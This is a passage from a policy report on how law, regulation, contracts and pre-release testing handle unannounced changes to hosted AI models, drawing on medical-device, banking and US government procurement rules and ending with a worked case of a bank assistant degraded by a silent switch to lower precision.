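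The high-risk duties were originally set to start in August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get new permission for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

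For AI devices, the FDA expects the plan to describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. For example, the plan for a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided each new version finds at least 92% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. If a new version finds only 90%, the manufacturer has to keep the old one.

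This rebuts the first premise of the governance argument, because the approval no longer depends on a single version. But the manufacturer has to control the update. If the device relies on a hosted model that its developer can replace overnight, the manufacturer can't promise to test each version before release.

Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules for medical devices have incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard. Where applicable, it requires a manufacturer to have a written agreement that a supplier will give notice before making changes that affect whether the supplied product meets the manufacturer's requirements. The duty falls on the manufacturer, so a model developer that refuses such terms breaks no device rule, but the manufacturer then has to find another supplier or another way to control the risk.

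### Banks

American banking regulators have long expected banks to validate the statistical models they use, such as those that predict loan defaults. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced the main guidance from 2011. Under the new text, banks should generally validate a model before first using it, understand how a vendor's model works and monitor its results. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

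A footnote excludes generative AI, so the guidance doesn't apply to an assistant built on a language model. The agencies say only that a bank's own governance should determine suitable controls for tools outside the guidance. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that even the models within its scope face no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements". Regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of other laws.

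In November 2026, the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" after a recent executive order. The framework, which is mainly for generative AI and AI agents, covers vendor risk, testing and performance monitoring, and ties the strength of a bank's controls to the consequences of failure. A simple program that can start payments might therefore need stricter controls than a sophisticated model that drafts internal documents. However, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks.

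State examiners have their own new playbook for AI. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape (2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State and federal examiners can both ask a bank how it handles model changes, but this doesn't oblige the bank's supplier to announce a change.

EU banks have a firmer basis for demanding notice. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank's contract for technology that supports a critical function must require the supplier to report developments that might materially affect its ability to meet agreed service levels. If those levels cover only uptime and response speed, the supplier may not have to report a model that answers promptly but wrongly, so the bank needs to include answer quality in them.

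### The US government's draft purchasing rules

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for US government agencies, has proposed the most specific duties on model changes. One draft of its clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), appeared in March. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, compare it with a revised version from June:

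| Subject | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | American AI systems only, with no foreign components | Maximise use of US-controlled models. No core model from companies controlled by adversary governments. Incidental foreign components allowed |
| Planned changes | 30 days' notice of material changes to the AI systems disclosed, or to service providers | 30 days' notice before adding, replacing or materially changing a model or a company that supplies or runs it |
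| Replacement of a model | Reasonable effort to offer the new version alongside the old for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) | 30 days' notice, plus a period of access to both |
| Change that weakens safeguards or makes answers less truthful | Notice within seven days of identifying it | The same |
| Emergency change | No separate rule | Immediate notice, followed by options for repair or reversal |
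| Companies behind the contractor | The contractor answers for them | The contractor passes the duties on to them or obtains signed assurances |

The March draft would also have required a record of "model routing decisions with accompanying rationale", which could reveal a fallback to a weaker model.

Neither version is in force. GSA requested comments by August 3 before deciding what to do next, according to its notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026).

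The origin rules could be hard to apply to derivatives. Anysphere's Composer 2 would presumably have failed the March test, because its weights came from a Chinese company's model. Under the June draft, a contractor might argue that an open-weight base model is an incidental open-source component. That seems a poor description of the source of most of a model's weights, but the published criteria don't rule out the argument.

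Contractors object more strongly to the duties to give notice. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argue that a contractor using another company's model has "no contractual leverage" to demand advance warning and often won't know about a change unless the developer publishes release notes. The group, which represents companies that sell to the government, wants the duty to cover only changes the contractor knows about or could reasonably discover.

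The objection is reasonable for planned changes, since a contractor can't give 30 days' notice of a change it learns about the day after it happens. It is weaker for the seven-day rule, because the seven days start only when the contractor identifies the change. But under that rule, a contractor that never tests its model may never have anything to report. Requiring regular tests would remove this advantage.

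The coalition also suggests that GSA itself negotiate terms with the main developers and publish a list of those that accept. This is probably the better solution, since the government has more bargaining power than a small contractor. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, calls the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. Such a developer may have no contract with anyone in the chain. But the developer can't alter a copy that a host has already downloaded, so the host should give notice of changes to a hosted open-weight model.

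In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies systematically extracted abilities from American models through distillation, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). CyberScoop quotes their claim that these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. An advisory doesn't ban purchases or require anyone to announce model changes. This one may make agencies warier of the six companies' models, but they would still need to know which products contain those models.

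The fourth premise is therefore too broad. Some laws and standards require companies to agree on what information to share, keep documents current or seek notice from suppliers. But a typical business customer in the United States still has no general legal right to advance notice of a model change, and gets that right only if its supplier agrees to it.

### Testing before accepting an update

A deployer can do some of the work without its supplier's help. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a system with three parts. A "production contract" (not a legal agreement) lists the deployer's own rules for acceptable behaviour, with measurable limits. A test suite groups prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with its limit before the deployer accepts an update.

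For example, the deployer of a coding assistant might require more than 95% of its database code to pass the tests, all of its structured data to have the right format, and none of its code to contain a security violation. The gate checks each limit separately, so an improvement in database code can't hide a formatting failure. If a group fails, engineers can adjust the prompt, change the surrounding software or switch to another model, then test again.

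Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models. They wrote 25 prompts covering login functions, data checks and structured output, and ran each by hand three to five times on Claude's website. Database and login functions stayed fairly stable from model to model, but structured output varied more. Claude Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in information the researchers hadn't requested.

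This is evidence that the method can find problems, but not that it reliably prevents them. The paper gives no overall pass rates, so readers can't check how much a single average would have hidden. Most comparisons are between models with different names, which a deployer would already know to test.

The one apparent silent change is also uncertain, because it rests on a single failure that could easily be chance. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have changed its infrastructure, but they also report that code from identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, and that the website gave them no control over randomness.

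Chance also makes the limits hard to set. If a model formats 99% of its answers correctly, a gate that requires 100 correct answers out of 100 will reject it 63% of the time, even if nobody changes anything. A run of 100 answers without a security violation doesn't prove that the model is safe, because the true violation rate could still be about 3%.

The gate also works only if the deployer can keep using the old version until the new one passes. A company that runs its own weights can do this, and so can a customer with a reliable snapshot. When a host changes the model behind an existing name, the update reaches users before the deployer can test it. The tests can then detect a problem but can't keep it from users, so the deployer needs another model or a human team ready to take over.

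### What to put in the contract

A deployer that wants to review model changes before they reach production, instead of detecting them afterward, needs its supplier's cooperation. Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance*, a law firm's guide for manufacturers, gives the example of an inspection tool that starts missing defects after a vendor updates its model. Without a record of the update, the manufacturer can't tell whether the cause was the new model, corrupted data or an attack. Foley recommends notice before material changes reach production, up-to-date records of the AI system's components, and rights to audit the supplier and preserve evidence.

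The wording of the notice clause matters, because "material" usually means material in the supplier's opinion. A developer might not have thought twice about adding the marks that broke the programs of some GPT-4 customers in 2023. A safer contract would list the changes that always count:

| Term | What the supplier would promise |
|---|---|
| Notice | To warn the customer before changing weights, precision, chat template, system prompt, safety filters or routing |
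| Pinning | To keep a named version available until a stated date, and to specify which of these parts stay fixed |
| Overlap | To offer the old and new versions together long enough for the customer to compare them |
| Emergencies | To tell the customer immediately after an urgent change, and offer a way back if one is safe |
| Records | To keep a log of which version and settings answered each request |
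| Suppliers | To obtain the same promises from every company it relies on |

The last term is easy to overlook. A bank can have an excellent contract with a reseller and still get no warning of a change if the reseller has no contract requiring its host to give one. Vendors' promises also need checking. Foley warns that a vendor's own statement may not be enough in a serious lawsuit or investigation. The hardware proofs and outside tests described earlier could provide further evidence.

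Large customers can probably negotiate terms like these. A small company usually has to accept a supplier's standard terms, so its practical choice is which supplier to use. Anthropic's public promise not to change the weights behind a model ID, for instance, may be more useful to a small company than a contract it couldn't get.

### When waiting is the greater risk

Notice and pinning can delay fixes. Suppose an update would stop two harmful answers a day but has a 5% chance of introducing a fault that would produce 1,000 wrong answers before anyone noticed. Accepting it immediately would lead to 50 wrong answers on average. Testing it for ten days first would allow 20 harmful answers in the meantime, so waiting is better if the tests would catch the fault and both kinds of answer are equally bad. Waiting 30 days would allow 60, so the bank would do better to accept the update at once or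 test faster.

Some repairs can't wait even a day. If a host discovers that an intruder has replaced its model, it should restore the original before notifying anyone. Advance notice can also help attackers. If a developer announces 30 days early that it will fix a way around its safeguards, people have a month to exploit the flaw.

These reasons justify fast changes, but not silent ones. A host that makes an emergency repair at night can email its customers in the morning without revealing how the attack worked. GSA's June draft requires immediate notice of emergency changes instead of 30 days' warning. The banking guidance similarly lets customers use a model before validation is complete, with closer monitoring.

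Pinning also delays repairs, because a customer that stays on an old snapshot keeps its known defects. The customer may also have to switch quickly when the developer retires the snapshot. Anthropic promises only 60 days' notice of retirement, so a customer that takes 90 days to approve a new model has to begin before the notice arrives. It should therefore keep testing newer models while it is pinned to an old one.

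Too many notices can also be a problem. A company that uses five hosted models, each with one change a month, will receive 60 notices a year. If re-testing takes one employee three days each time, it will take 180 working days, most of that employee's year. A small company can save the full test for large changes and run a short automatic one after the rest. Companies with similar products could share test questions, although each would still need some about its own work. If even the short test is too much, it is safer to give the model a narrower job than to rely on an old approval.

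### A bank's assistant changes overnight

Suppose an American bank approves an assistant that answers questions about debit-card payments. The assistant uses an open-weight model, which the bank calls through a host's endpoint. In the bank's tests, the model correctly answered 999 of 1,000 questions about deadlines. One night, the host replaces its 8-bit copy of the model with a 4-bit one to save money, but keeps the same model name.

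Under federal rules, customers generally have 60 days after the bank sends a statement to report an error in an electronic payment. After the change, the assistant says 30 days in one of every ten answers about this deadline. If 200 customers ask each day, 20 get the wrong answer, and some of them give up on money they could have recovered. The assistant responds as quickly as before, so the bank's technical dashboard looks normal.

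The model's developer can't warn the bank, because it released the weights months ago and doesn't know what the host has done. The host knows, but has no general duty under US law to tell the bank. If their contract requires notice of a change in precision, the bank could have tested the 4-bit copy first and refused it. But the host may have complied with a contract that promises only that the endpoint will be available 99.9% of the time.

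Without notice, the bank depends on its own tests. If it asks 50 varied questions about deadlines every night, it has a 99.5% chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. The original model would cause a false alarm on about 5% of nights, so the bank should ask a second set of questions before shutting the assistant down. If it tests nightly, the bank will probably discover the problem after about 20 customers have received wrong answers, but that number could reach 600 if it tests monthly.

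Once the bank confirms the fault, it can route customers' questions about deadlines to its staff or switch to a copy of the approved model on another host. It then has to find the customers who received the wrong answer. Its conversation logs should identify them, and the host's version records would show how far back to search. If neither company kept records, the bank may have to write to everyone who has used the assistant since it last passed a test.

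The bank remains responsible to its customers, few of whom will have heard of the host. It must still investigate errors reported within 60 days, even if a supplier's model generated an answer of 30 days. The bank would have a strong claim against the host for its costs if the contract specified an 8-bit copy, and a much weaker one if it specified only the model's name.
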